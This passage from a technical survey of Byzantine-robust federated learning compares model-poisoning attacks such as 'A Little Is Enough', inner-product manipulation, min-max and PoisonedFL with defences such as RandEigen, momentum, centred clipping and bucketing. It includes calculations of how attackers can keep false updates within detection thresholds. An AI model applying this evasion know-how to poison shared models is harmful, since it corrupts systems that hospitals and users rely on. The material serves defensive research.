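| MNIST | 94.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 93.4 |
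| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 76.8 |
| SST2 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 |

RandEigen also did about as well as the chunked filter against older attacks, and lost at most about two points of accuracy when there was no attack. It took about 2 seconds per round on the image models, compared with 37 for the chunked filter. The times reported for BERT are hard to interpret. BERT has about 500 times as many parameters as the image models, and its experiments used a fifth as many clients, so a running time proportional to n·d should be about 100 times longer, but the reported time was slightly shorter, at 1.7 seconds.

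These results show that RandEigen withstands an attack designed to defeat a different defence. HiDRA places its vectors just below a known threshold in each chunk, but RandEigen has neither chunks nor a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of the attack they tested is "not stealthy", and they did not test an attack designed to exploit RandEigen's stopping rule. With 20 per cent attackers, one of the safeguards in that rule has no effect, because 1 − 5ε is zero.

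The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it first appears. For ε up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected bias is at most β times the greatest honest standard deviation in any direction, where

β = √20·(2/ε + 2).

The dimension d does not appear in β, but ε is in the denominator, so the limit becomes looser as the fraction of malicious clients falls. The limit is 116 when one client in twelve is malicious and 903 when one in a hundred is. With one in twelve, the original filter's error is of order √ε, or 0.29, and the simple median's bias is at most about 114 for unit noise and a million coordinates. RandEigen therefore has no proven advantage over the median until models have more than about a million coordinates, though its actual bias may be far below the limit.

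The random projection can also hide an attack. It compresses honest noise of length 1,000 into about 1,400 coordinates, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 27 in each direction. A shift of 30 keeps roughly the same length, so attackers who were 30 standard deviations out along one direction are then only about 1.1 standard deviations out, and a filter can hardly tell them from honest clients. This calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions. Real gradients vary more in some directions than in others, which may reduce this effect. The tests by Lee and colleagues do not show whether it does, because they chose attacks whose updates were often much larger than honest ones.

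### When there are far fewer clients than coordinates

The filter's guarantee requires enough honest clients for their measured variance to be close to the true variance in every direction. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, if d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of clients that are attackers, this takes on the order of d/ε clients when the server knows only a limit on the variance, and d/ε² when the noise resembles a normal distribution. For a million parameters and 10 per cent attackers, that is ten million or a hundred million clients in every round, while a typical round has at most a few thousand.

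With too few clients, honest noise is enough to make the variance very large in some directions. In the example with unit noise, 100 honest clients would have noise vectors that are all about 1,000 long and almost at right angles to one another. Along the direction of one client's noise, that client is about 1,000 from the average, while the other 99 are close to the average. The variance along that direction is therefore about 1,000²/100 = 10,000, although the true variance is 1. The greatest variance in any direction is slightly higher, at about 10,200.

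A filter with a threshold of 9 would keep removing honest clients here, even without an attack. If the server raises the threshold to 10,000 to prevent this, the limit √(ε·ξ) rises from about 1 to 32. The noise level is about d/n, so the limit is of order √(εd/n) and grows with √d again.

The same noise can hide the attackers' direction. By a standard result on random covariance matrices, the server can learn about an attack from the direction of greatest variance only if the attack adds more variance than about √(d/n), which is 100 here. If 10 of the 100 clients are attackers and each shifts its update by 30, they add only 81. The filter then finds a direction almost unrelated to the attack, and most of the clients it removes are honest.

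An attack of this size still matters because the attackers can move the average by 3 along a direction of their choice in every round. The average of the 90 honest updates is about 105 from the true gradient, but that error changes randomly from round to round and is spread over a million directions, so it is only about 0.1 along any fixed direction.

RandEigen's proof has the same problem because it uses the variance measured among the honest clients who are present. With 100 clients and unit noise, the honest standard deviation that it multiplies by β is therefore about 100 instead of 1. Choudhary and colleagues likewise note that the honest variance in such bounds may depend on d. Splitting the vector into chunks does not fully solve the problem. With 1,000 coordinates per chunk and noise equally strong in all directions, the greatest variance among 100 honest clients would still be about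 17 times the true value.

Real gradients may be easier to filter if most of their variation lies in a few directions, because the other directions then contain less noise. Attackers who send identical vectors, as in HiDRA, are easy to find in a small federation, since the distance between their vectors is zero while honest updates are 1,414 apart. But attackers who each add the same modest shift to an honestly computed update are about as far from one another as honest clients are.

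## How much harm can an attacker do while looking normal?

Robust estimation and anomaly detection both depend on malicious updates differing from honest ones. Attackers who keep their updates within the normal range of honest updates can still push the model in a direction they choose. They can push it further when honest updates vary more, and in neural networks honest updates vary a great deal.

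### Hiding behind a few honest clients

*A Little Is Enough* calculates how far attackers can shift a coordinate while controlling its median. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value v, somewhat above the honest average μ. A majority is 26 clients, so the attackers need two honest clients to send values above v. In ascending order, the list then contains 24 honest values, 24 copies of v and two honest values, so the median is v. The attackers therefore choose the highest v that two of the 26 honest clients are likely to exceed.

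In general, the attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients above v. If honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the attackers send v = μ + zσ, where z is the largest number for which

Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below μ + zσ.

| | 24 attackers in 50 | 12 attackers in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients | 26 | 38 |
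| Honest clients needed above v | 2 | 14 |
| Share of honest clients below v | 24/26 = 92.3% | 24/38 = 63.2% |
| Permitted shift z | 1.43 | 0.34 |

Halving the number of attackers reduces the permitted shift by about three quarters, because the attackers then need many more honest clients on their side of the median. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* gave a shift of 1.75 for 24 attackers because it divided by all 50 clients. Only the 26 honest clients follow the normal distribution, and only about one of them would exceed 1.75. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, quoted the formula with only the honest clients.

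The attackers lose little by hiding. If the 24 attackers sent enormous values instead, the median would fall between the two highest honest values, about 1.76σ above the average. With 12 attackers, it would be about 0.40σ above. In both cases the hidden attack produces more than 80 per cent of the largest possible shift, so a detector that only forces attackers to hide removes less than a fifth of the harm they can do to a median.

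If all clients have similar data, the attackers also do not need to see the other clients' updates, because they can estimate μ and σ from the clients they control.

### The damage reported in 2019

The same attack works on Krum for a different reason. If honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of a million coordinates, and every attacker sends the honest average plus 1 in every coordinate, then each attacker is about 1,414 from every honest client. Honest clients are about as far from one another, but the attackers are at distance zero from each other. With 51 clients, ten of them malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. Nine of an attacker's distances are zero, so its score is about 30/39 of an honest client's. Krum therefore selects an attacker's update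 and applies the whole shift, whereas averaging all the updates would apply about a fifth of it.

*A Little Is Enough* reports tests with 51 clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The model had about a million parameters, and a fifth of the clients shifted every coordinate by one standard deviation.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
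| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

These falls must be relative, because the model reached only 59.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when 5 per cent of clients were malicious. The plain mean did best, but a server cannot rely on it, because the attackers could have one client send a huge update in case the server uses no defence.

These tests used shifts of 1 and 1.5 standard deviations, well above the formula's limit of about 0.36 for 12 attackers among 51 clients. Bulyan is a partial exception because, if its first step keeps all 12 attackers, they make up 12 of the 27 selected clients and the limit rises to 1.11. The other results show that shifts of about one standard deviation did serious damage, but not that the formula predicts the damage.

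Later researchers have often set the size of the shift in other ways. *FedSECA* (2024) found the formula's value ineffective in a cross-silo setting and used a shift slightly above 1 standard deviation instead. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) still tests the attack, but its attackers try six shifts between −2 and 2 standard deviations and choose the one that moves the output of the server's rule furthest.

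### Pushing against the gradient

A small bias is most harmful when the true gradient is small too. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that limiting the bias does not ensure that training makes progress. Much like Blanchard and colleagues' criterion for Krum, theirs requires that the expected aggregate does not point against the true gradient g:

g · E[F(g₁, …, gₙ)] ≥ 0,

where F is the aggregation rule and E denotes the expected value. If the bias is larger than the gradient, attackers can make this product negative, and the model then gets worse with every step. The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the attackers' chance comes eventually in any run that is going well.

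In the inner-product manipulation attack, each attacker sends −ε′ times the honest average, where ε′ is a positive number. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) notes that this resembles the attack in *A Little Is Enough*. In both, the false update is the honest average plus a multiple of a vector, which is the negative of the standard deviation in *A Little Is Enough* and the negative of the honest average in inner-product manipulation.

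Xie and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the median fails. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest average. These attackers are easy to spot, but they could get the same median by both sending −0.1, as one of the honest clients does.

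Xie and colleagues prove that attackers who make up the largest possible minority can reverse the median once every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than

σ/√(n − f − 1).

With 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, this is 0.29σ. If the attackers all send very low values, the median is the lowest honest value, whose expected value is at least 0.29σ below the average. For normally distributed noise it is about 1.67σ below, so the reversal can begin much sooner than the theorem guarantees.

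Attackers have to send less extreme values to fool Krum. In another example from the same paper, six honest clients send values between 0 and 0.5 with an average of 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. The attackers' values are identical and close to the lowest honest values, so they get a score of 0.024, while the lowest honest score is 0.030. Krum picks the value with the lowest score, so it returns −0.1.

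In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, the median failed against 12 attackers for positive values of ε′. Krum, with 11 attackers, failed when ε′ was small or equal to 1, but withstood much larger values. A plain mean would have withstood 11 attackers at ε′ = 0.1, because it would still point the right way, at about half its normal length. It reverses only when ε′ exceeds 14/11, or about 1.27.

Earlier tests missed these failures because they used attacks that were easier to defend against. Blanchard and colleagues had attackers send the gradient reversed and scaled up to a large magnitude, which Krum easily rejects. Yin and colleagues used flipped labels, which Xie and colleagues think very likely put false values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel out.

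These attacks don't contradict the proofs, since Krum's guarantee does not cover the region near a minimum. A NeurIPS reviewer reasonably asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their assumptions. But almost every successful training run gets close to a minimum, and the attacks show that a server cannot assume that what happens there is harmless.

### As far out as two honest clients are apart

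Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who designed the DnC filter, replaced the fixed shift with one that the attackers compute afresh in each round. In their min-max attack from 2021, every attacker sends

ḡ + γp,

where ḡ is the honest average, p is a chosen direction of length 1, and γ is the length of the shift. The attackers use the largest γ for which their update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A stricter version, min-sum, adds up an attacker's squared distances to all honest clients and keeps the total no higher than the highest such total for an honest client.

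If honest updates have unit noise in each of a million coordinates, two of them are about 1,414 apart, and the attacker can place its updates about 1,000 from the honest mean (γ ≈ 1,000). If a fifth of the clients send such updates, the plain mean moves by 200. A server that measures only distances between updates cannot reject them for being too far away. One honest client with unusual data makes the attack stronger, because the limit on γ depends on the largest distance between any two honest updates.

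The spectral filter could still catch the attackers in this example. Their shared shift adds about 160,000 to the variance along p, while noise alone, with 100 clients, produces a variance of about 10,200 in its widest direction. The attackers would have to use a much smaller shift to evade the filter, such as the shift of 30 that went undetected in the earlier example. Whether a shift that small does enough harm depends on how long they can sustain it.

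### Small pushes and fixed thresholds

If 12 of 50 clients shift a coordinate by the permitted 0.34σ, a plain mean moves by about 0.08σ per round. The random error in the honest average is about 0.16σ, twice as large, so it hides the shift in any one round. Over 100 rounds, the shifts add up to about 8σ, but the random errors add up to only about 1.6σ because they mostly cancel out. Under the median, the shifts would add up to about 34σ.

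The honest clients' gradients counteract this drift. They grow as the model moves away from a minimum, and the drift stops when their pull balances the attackers' push. This happens early if the loss rises steeply in the attackers' direction, but the model can move a long way first if the loss is nearly flat.

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, prove a more general result about defences that accept an update if its distance from some reference is below a threshold. They separately treat rules that test how an update behaves. If a participant can use a distance test to separate harmful from beneficial updates perfectly, they have nothing to learn from the others, because they could generate candidate updates, keep those that pass, and build the best possible model alone. The search might take impossibly long,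 but the theorem ignores computing time. Anyone who does benefit from collaboration must therefore accept some harmful updates. An attacker who stays within the threshold for τ rounds can send updates whose total length is τ times the threshold.

One experiment used 20 users and the MNIST digits. Two of the users were malicious and tried to turn every model parameter into zero. The experiment tested three defences: Multi-Krum; a limit on the length of updates; and self-centred clipping, in which users exchange updates without a server and each shortens the difference between the others' updates and its own. When all users had similar data, the honest users' models improved under all three defences but also kept moving towards the attackers' target.

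Raising the threshold in self-centred clipping helped both honest users and attackers. At 0.5, the attackers made very slow progress, but honest users learned nothing in 50 passes through the data, even without an attack. At 1, both made some progress. At 5, honest users learned quickly, but the attackers took almost complete control within the 50 passes.

Raynal and Troncoso also tried an adaptive threshold, which each user sets to the root-mean-square distance between its own update and the others'. The two attackers almost tripled it by sending updates that increased these distances, and Raynal and Troncoso conclude that adaptive thresholds give attackers another way to attack. The experiment is good evidence against this threshold but weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general. It is another case of the masking problem, because a root-mean-square distance, like a standard deviation,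 has a breakdown point of zero. Two attackers among 20 users could not have pushed a median distance outside the range of distances to honest users' updates.

One experiment used a diabetes dataset and ten users, two of them malicious. Under all three rules, the model's error rate settled at 32 per cent, matching the best result in the medical study whose set-up the experiment copied. But the model had learned to answer "no diabetes" for everyone. Most people in the test data did not have the disease, so a hospital that checked only the overall error rate would not have noticed the problem.

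The theorem is less damaging to robust estimation than it sounds, because it rules out perfect separation of good updates from bad ones, which a robust rule does not attempt. Multiplying the threshold by the number of rounds also overestimates how far the model moves. Two attackers at the threshold can shift an average of 20 updates by at most a tenth of the threshold per round, and the honest clients pull the model back. In Kloft and Laskov's calculation for a learning detector, this pull stops the drift at ε/(1 − ε) radii.

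The trade-off in the experiments remains, though, because a threshold loose enough to accept honest updates also lets attackers deviate just as far. The server can tighten the threshold without excluding honest clients only if their updates become more alike.

### Averaging each client over time

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, average each client's gradients over many rounds, which makes honest updates more alike. They first prove that some use of history is necessary by showing that, without it, the ambiguity that limits any estimate in a single round persists through a whole training run.

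In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the clients sent 10 and the rest sent 0, and the server could not tell whether the tens were rare honest values or false ones. If it receives such a mixture in every round and looks at each round separately, it will train the wrong model in at least one of the two cases. Its excess loss will be at least of order εσ²/λ, where λ is the curvature of the loss, and more training will not remove it. This limit applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and any other method whose result would stay the same if clients swapped names between rounds.

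A server that records who sent what can tell the two cases apart. Suppose about ten of 1,000 clients send the value 10 in each round. If all the clients are honest, each will have sent it about once on average after 100 rounds. If 60 attackers are responsible, each attacker will have sent it about 17 times on average, and the other clients will never have sent it. But this works only if the attackers keep the same identities. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients can be malicious in each round, the limit applies to every algorithm. A phone network in which most devices contribute once is close to that case.

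Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ(t), each client sends

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β)·gᵢ(t) + β·mᵢ(t−1),

a running average in which older gradients count less and less. With β = 0.9, it covers roughly the last ten rounds, and with β = 0.99 the last hundred. Independent noise largely cancels out in such an average, but a constant push does not.

| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
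|---|---|---|---|
| Honest noise | σ | 0.23σ | 0.07σ |
| A constant push of 0.34σ, in standard deviations of that noise | 0.34 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Push that fits the formula for 12 attackers in 50 | 0.34σ | 0.08σ | 0.02σ |

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes how attackers can adapt by calculating their shift from the momentum vectors instead of the gradients. This keeps them hidden, but the shift has to be much smaller, as the last row shows. Momentum therefore reduces the harm even if the server never identifies an attacker.

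The convergence proof uses the same idea. Karimireddy and colleagues call a rule robust if its expected squared bias is at most c·ε·ρ², where c is a constant and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. Momentum reduces ρ², and so the bias of any rule that meets this definition. Longer training runs use more momentum and smaller steps, so that after T rounds the average squared gradient is of order

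√((σ²/T)·(1/n + ε)).

This error bound goes to zero as T grows, so the error floor that attackers cause in the earlier proofs disappears. Momentum has a similar effect to larger batches but needs no extra computation, because it reuses gradients from earlier rounds. Training is slower, though, because those gradients were computed on older models and stay relevant only if the server takes small steps. With 100 clients, 10 per cent of them malicious, the formula implies that training needs about 11 times as many rounds as it would without attackers to reach the same accuracy.

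Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, using the previous round's aggregate as the starting point v. Momentum vectors change slowly, so v is usually a good guess and a single pass of clipping is enough. With a clipping threshold of τ, an attacker can move the result by at most τ/n from v, whatever it sends. Their proof covers up to 10 per cent malicious clients, with c = 4,000. At that share, the permitted bias is about 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors, so the theorem is little help in predicting how accurate the model will be after a given number of rounds. They did not try to optimise the constants.

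Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five were malicious in most tests, and 11 in the tests of inner-product manipulation. Momentum improved most of the rules they tested, and centred clipping did best in almost every case. Against *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation, centred clipping performed almost as well as training without attackers.

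Detection can also use clients' history. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) calls the attack from *A Little Is Enough* the hardest in earlier work and proposes a method that excludes clients whose behaviour looks suspicious over several rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent exclusion high-risk. Momentum avoids that risk because it doesn't require deciding which clients are malicious.

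### Attacks that stay consistent

Attackers can also take earlier rounds into account. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that many older attacks are weaker than they could be because their false updates keep changing direction. When an attack maximised the damage in each round separately, about 10 per cent of the coordinates in a false update changed sign from one round to the next during the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random signs, and the model recovered.

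The PoisonedFL attack picks a random sign for every parameter at the start and pushes the model in that direction throughout training. A random direction is enough because a neural network stops working when its parameters move far enough in almost any direction. The attackers need no information about honest clients or the server's defence. They infer the usual size of honest updates from changes in the shared model, and they check every round whether the model has moved their way over the last 50 rounds. With a million parameters, only 50.12 per cent of the signs of that movement have to match theirs to rule out chance at the 1 per cent level. If fewer match, the attackers assume that the server is rejecting their updates and push less hard.

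Xie, Fang and Gong tested the attack with 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients, with a tenth of them taking part in each round. The table shows the model's error rate on MNIST, which would be 90% with random guessing.

| Defence | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.1 | 2.3 | 97.9 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
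| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 75.3 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 88.6 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 6.7 | 95.2 | 90.0 |

*A Little Is Enough* had almost no effect in Xie, Fang and Gong's tests, although its attackers could see every honest update. The damage reported in 2019 therefore does not occur in every setting. Min-max did much more harm to the plain mean than to most of the defences, the reverse of the ranking in the 2019 tests. On CIFAR-10, min-max was more effective against the robust rules, raising the error from 35 to 49 per cent with the trimmed mean and from 34 to 55 per cent with the median.

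PoisonedFL defeated every defence in the table. FLDetector fails because it flags clients whose updates are hard to predict from their past ones, and PoisonedFL's updates keep the same signs in every round. FLAME resisted best on another dataset, of customers' purchases, where the error rose only from 12 to 28 per cent. Xie, Fang and Gong also built a detector for clients whose signs never change, but attackers could evade it by flipping a small share of the signs at random in each round, which hardly weakened the attack.

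Xie, Fang and Gong ran these tests on their own attack, and one client in six was fake. That is a large share for a phone network, although they point out that an attacker can simulate phones on a laptop. More importantly, the eight defences they tested did not include worker momentum or centred clipping. Momentum should expose a push that never changes direction, or at least force the attacker to reduce it. In these tests, however, each client takes part in only about one round in ten, so its running average would consist largely of gradients from much older models.

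Karimireddy and colleagues' proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so their updates differ only by noise, which momentum averages out over many rounds. If the clients' distributions differ, part of the distance between honest updates is the same in every round. The children's hospital will pull the model in its own direction throughout training, and momentum will not bring its updates closer to those of the other nine.

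## What happens when honest clients differ from one another?

Hospitals that treat different patients would send different gradients even if each used all its data and made no sampling error. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Distributed Learning* that noise-reduction methods therefore help little when clients are heterogeneous.

### The tenth hospital

Suppose that nine hospitals treat mostly adults and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 in some coordinate, while a children's hospital sends −3. The correct average is 0.6 if all ten are honest and 1.0 if the tenth is an attacker, but the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases.

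Both kinds of defence give roughly the answer that would be right if the children's hospital were an attacker. The median and Krum return 1.0, and the trimmed mean with b = 1 returns 0.975. A detector that uses the median and the scaled MAD gives the hospital a score of 27, so the server excludes it and again gets 1.0. If the hospital is honest, the error is about 0.4 and has the same direction in every round. A detector that compares each client with its own past, such as FLDetector, could in principle avoid this mistake, but it would also accept an attacker who pushes steadily in one direction.

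The server could instead loosen its threshold until the children's hospital passes. It would then have to accept any value down to −3, including an attacker's, whereas the other nine hospitals alone would have justified a minimum of about 0.8. This most helps attackers who scale their shift to the spread of honest updates. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation become much more effective when attackers adjust them to the larger variance, and often do more damage than min-max and min-sum.

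### A lower breakdown point

The convergence theorem for similar and moderately different clients assumed a fixed limit G² on the variance of the honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even in simple problems. In their example, two honest clients fit a line through the origin with slope w. One client's data give the gradient w, while the other's give 0 whatever the slope. The variance is therefore w²/4, which grows without limit as w increases.

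They use a weaker condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which requires that for every set of parameters

V ≤ G² + B²·‖ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the average of the honest clients' exact gradients and V is their variance. G limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where ḡ is zero. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point. In the example with two clients, ḡ is w/2 and V is exactly its square, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

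Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a limited error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The breakdown point is therefore one half only if B is zero. Below it, the excess loss on a strongly convex problem with minimum curvature λ can still be as high as

(G²/8λ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

whatever algorithm the server uses. The table applies both results to ten clients.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most attackers that any algorithm could withstand | Unavoidable excess loss with one attacker, in units of G²/λ |
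|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 33% | 3 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 17% | 1 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 9% | 0 | unlimited |

A simplified version of their proof explains the formula. Suppose that only four of ten hospitals have any information to send about a certain parameter. Two of them send updates implying that its best value is 0, and the other two send updates implying a distant value z. The remaining six have no relevant patients and send a gradient of zero. Either pair could be the attackers. Whichever pair is honest, two of the eight honest clients have the same gradient and six have a gradient of zero, which makes V three times the squared length of ḡ. B² is therefore 3 and the breakdown point is one fifth, exactly the attackers' share. Any value that the server chooses is wrong by at least half the distance to z in one of the two cases, and z can be as far away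 as the attackers like. The honest majority of eight does not help, because six of them have no data about the parameter.

Robust training can come close to these limits. With an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared gradient settles at or below

κG²/(1 − κB²),

provided that κB² is less than 1. The smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would make this condition match the breakdown point exactly, but Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves it. The gap can be wide. With five attackers among 100 clients, the guaranteed κ of 0.35 for the trimmed mean covers values of B² up to about 2.8, while the impossibility result begins only at 18.

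The remaining error disappears if G is zero, which happens when a single model fits every client's data perfectly. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, had already shown that training can reach the exact optimum if the model has enough parameters to achieve this fit and the clients do not differ too much. No model could fit the data perfectly if hospitals recorded the same diagnosis by different criteria, because their labels would contradict each other.

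Allouah and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding only one digit, and one to nine attackers who reversed their gradients. Four robust rules all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, which is the breakdown point for B² = 2, even with a mixing step described below. The theorem gives a reason why rules can break down well before attackers make up half of the clients, although the failure of four rules does not prove that every rule would fail.

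### Copying an honest client

When honest clients differ enough, a robust rule can fail without any attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which just over half the clients hold the value 1 and the rest hold −1. With 21 clients, 11 of them at 1, the average is about 0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. No client's value is close to the average, so a rule that selects the most typical value estimates the average badly.

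Their mimic attack exploits this weakness. The attackers pick one honest client and send copies of its update in every round. Suppose ten honest clients send 1, ten send −1, and five attackers copy a client that sends 1. The median becomes 1, although the honest average is 0. The plain mean moves only to 0.2, but the copied client's weight in it rises from 5 to 24 per cent.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, five of them malicious. The table gives the trained model's accuracy in per cent.

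| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |

If attackers copy an honest client's update, a filter that judges each update on its own cannot tell them from that client. Six identical updates among 25 are easy to notice, but the server cannot tell which of the six is the original. FoolsGold would give all six a weight of zero, so attackers could use it to exclude an honest client of their choice. They could also add a little noise to hide the copying. However, they have to see the victim's update before they send their own, which a Byzantine client can do by definition but a compromised phone usually cannot.

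### Mixing updates before aggregation

One remedy is to make the vectors more alike before applying a robust rule. González and colleagues include several such steps in ByzFL because robust rules can otherwise discard honest updates as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing:

1. The server shuffles the clients at random and divides them into groups of s.
2. It averages the updates within each group.
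3. It applies the robust rule to the group averages.

In the mimic example, 15 clients send 1 and ten send −1. If the clients are shuffled into groups of two, with one left over, about half the pairs contain one client of each sort and average 0. The median of the group averages is then 0, the correct value, in about 98 per cent of shuffles.

Bucketing reduces the expected squared distance between honest vectors by a factor of s. However, one attacker can contaminate a whole group, so the share of false vectors can also increase by a factor of s. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore choose the largest s that keeps this share within the limit the rule can tolerate. When 10 per cent of clients are malicious, s is two for Krum and four for the geometric median. They prove that the expected squared error of both rules is then proportional to ε. Without bucketing, the error of either rule can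 remain large even when there are very few attackers.

The method adds almost no computing time but reduces the rule's tolerance for attackers. Wang and colleagues point out that groups of two can reduce a breakdown point of one half to one quarter if every attacker lands in a different group. The guarantee also holds only on average over the random shuffles. And if one group's average looks abnormal, it does not show which member to investigate.

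Nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*, needs no random choices:

1. For each client, the server finds the n − f updates closest to that client's own, counting its own as one of them.
2. It replaces the client's update with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n averages.

In the mimic example, with f = 5, each client averages over 20 updates. A client at 1 has 15 neighbours at 1 and five at −1, so its average is 0.5. A client at −1 has ten neighbours at each value, so its average is 0. The median of these averages is 0.5, so the error is half that of the median alone.

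If the original rule has the coefficient κ, the combination has one of at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use this result to show that Krum with NNM comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule. Their formula for Krum alone is slightly looser than the one by Bareilles and colleagues. By that formula, NNM lowers Krum's guaranteed κ from 6.3 to 3.1 with five attackers among 100 clients, but raises it from 8 to 18 with two among ten. Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee improves only if the attackers' share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. This limit applies only to the proof, and NNM may still help in practice when there are more attackers. Like Krum, NNM requires the server to compare every pair of clients.

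Some systems clip long updates before aggregating them. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods with optimal guarantees have often succeeded in practice because of this step. A fixed clipping limit makes these methods more robust to some attacks but can be useless or even harmful against others.

Neither kind of mixing restores the influence of the children's hospital. With f = 1, NNM gives each of the nine other hospitals the average of those nine, which is 1.0, so the median is still 1.0. If the server uses groups of two, the children's hospital affects only one of the five group averages, and the median stays close to 1. Mixing helps when honest clients fall into several sizeable groups, but the server still cannot tell a single unusual client from a single attacker.

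### When the plain mean does better

The choice of rule also depends on what attackers can change. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies attackers who can only mislabel their examples. It proves that when the clients' data differ enough, the plain mean's error is of the smallest possible order, and that leading robust rules do not always do better.

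This is because a false label can change a gradient by only a limited amount. In softmax regression, a simple classifier that the paper analyses, the gradient for one example is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the input. Replacing the label changes this gradient by at most √2 times the length of the input, whereas a client that sends arbitrary vectors has no such limit.

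When honest clients differ enough, the plain mean can have a better guarantee than a robust rule, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one client in ten mislabels its data and its gradient is a distance D from the honest average. The plain mean then moves by D/10, while a robust rule with the smallest possible κ, which is 1/8 here, can be wrong by up to 0.35·√V. The plain mean therefore has the better guarantee if D is less than about 3.5 times √V. The false labels limit D, but V increases as the honest clients become more different. When their data are similar, V is small and the plain mean's advantage can disappear. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' test of flipped labels, in which clients had similar data and the median did about ten points better than the mean.

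*Byzantine Failures Harm the Generalization of Robust Distributed Learning Algorithms* (2025) proves that arbitrary false updates can harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data can.

A phone manufacturer that can ensure its training software is intact may therefore have good reason to use the plain mean. But the result depends entirely on the software being intact, since a single client that bypasses it can send −59 and control the average. The result also concerns overall learning error, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged.

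### Preparing for too many attackers, or too few

Most robust rules need an estimate of the number of attackers. Let f̂ be the number that the server prepares for, and f the number actually present. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that a rule's worst-case error in the absence of attackers increases with f̂. In terms of the coefficient κ, the minimum is

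f̂/(n − f̂).

In the worst case, all clients are honest, f̂ of them send 1, and the rest send 0. A rule that can withstand f̂ attackers has to return exactly 0, because the clients that send 0 agree perfectly and might be the only honest ones. The correct average is f̂/n, so the rule is off by f̂/n. The square of this error, divided by the variance, gives the formula above. The loss is therefore greatest when a group of honest clients differs from all the others and is as large as the number of attackers the server is prepared for.

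Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to any number of attackers up to f̂ and find that κ must be at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). The table gives this minimum for 100 clients.

| Attackers the server prepares for | None present | 5 present | 20 present |
|---|---|---|---|
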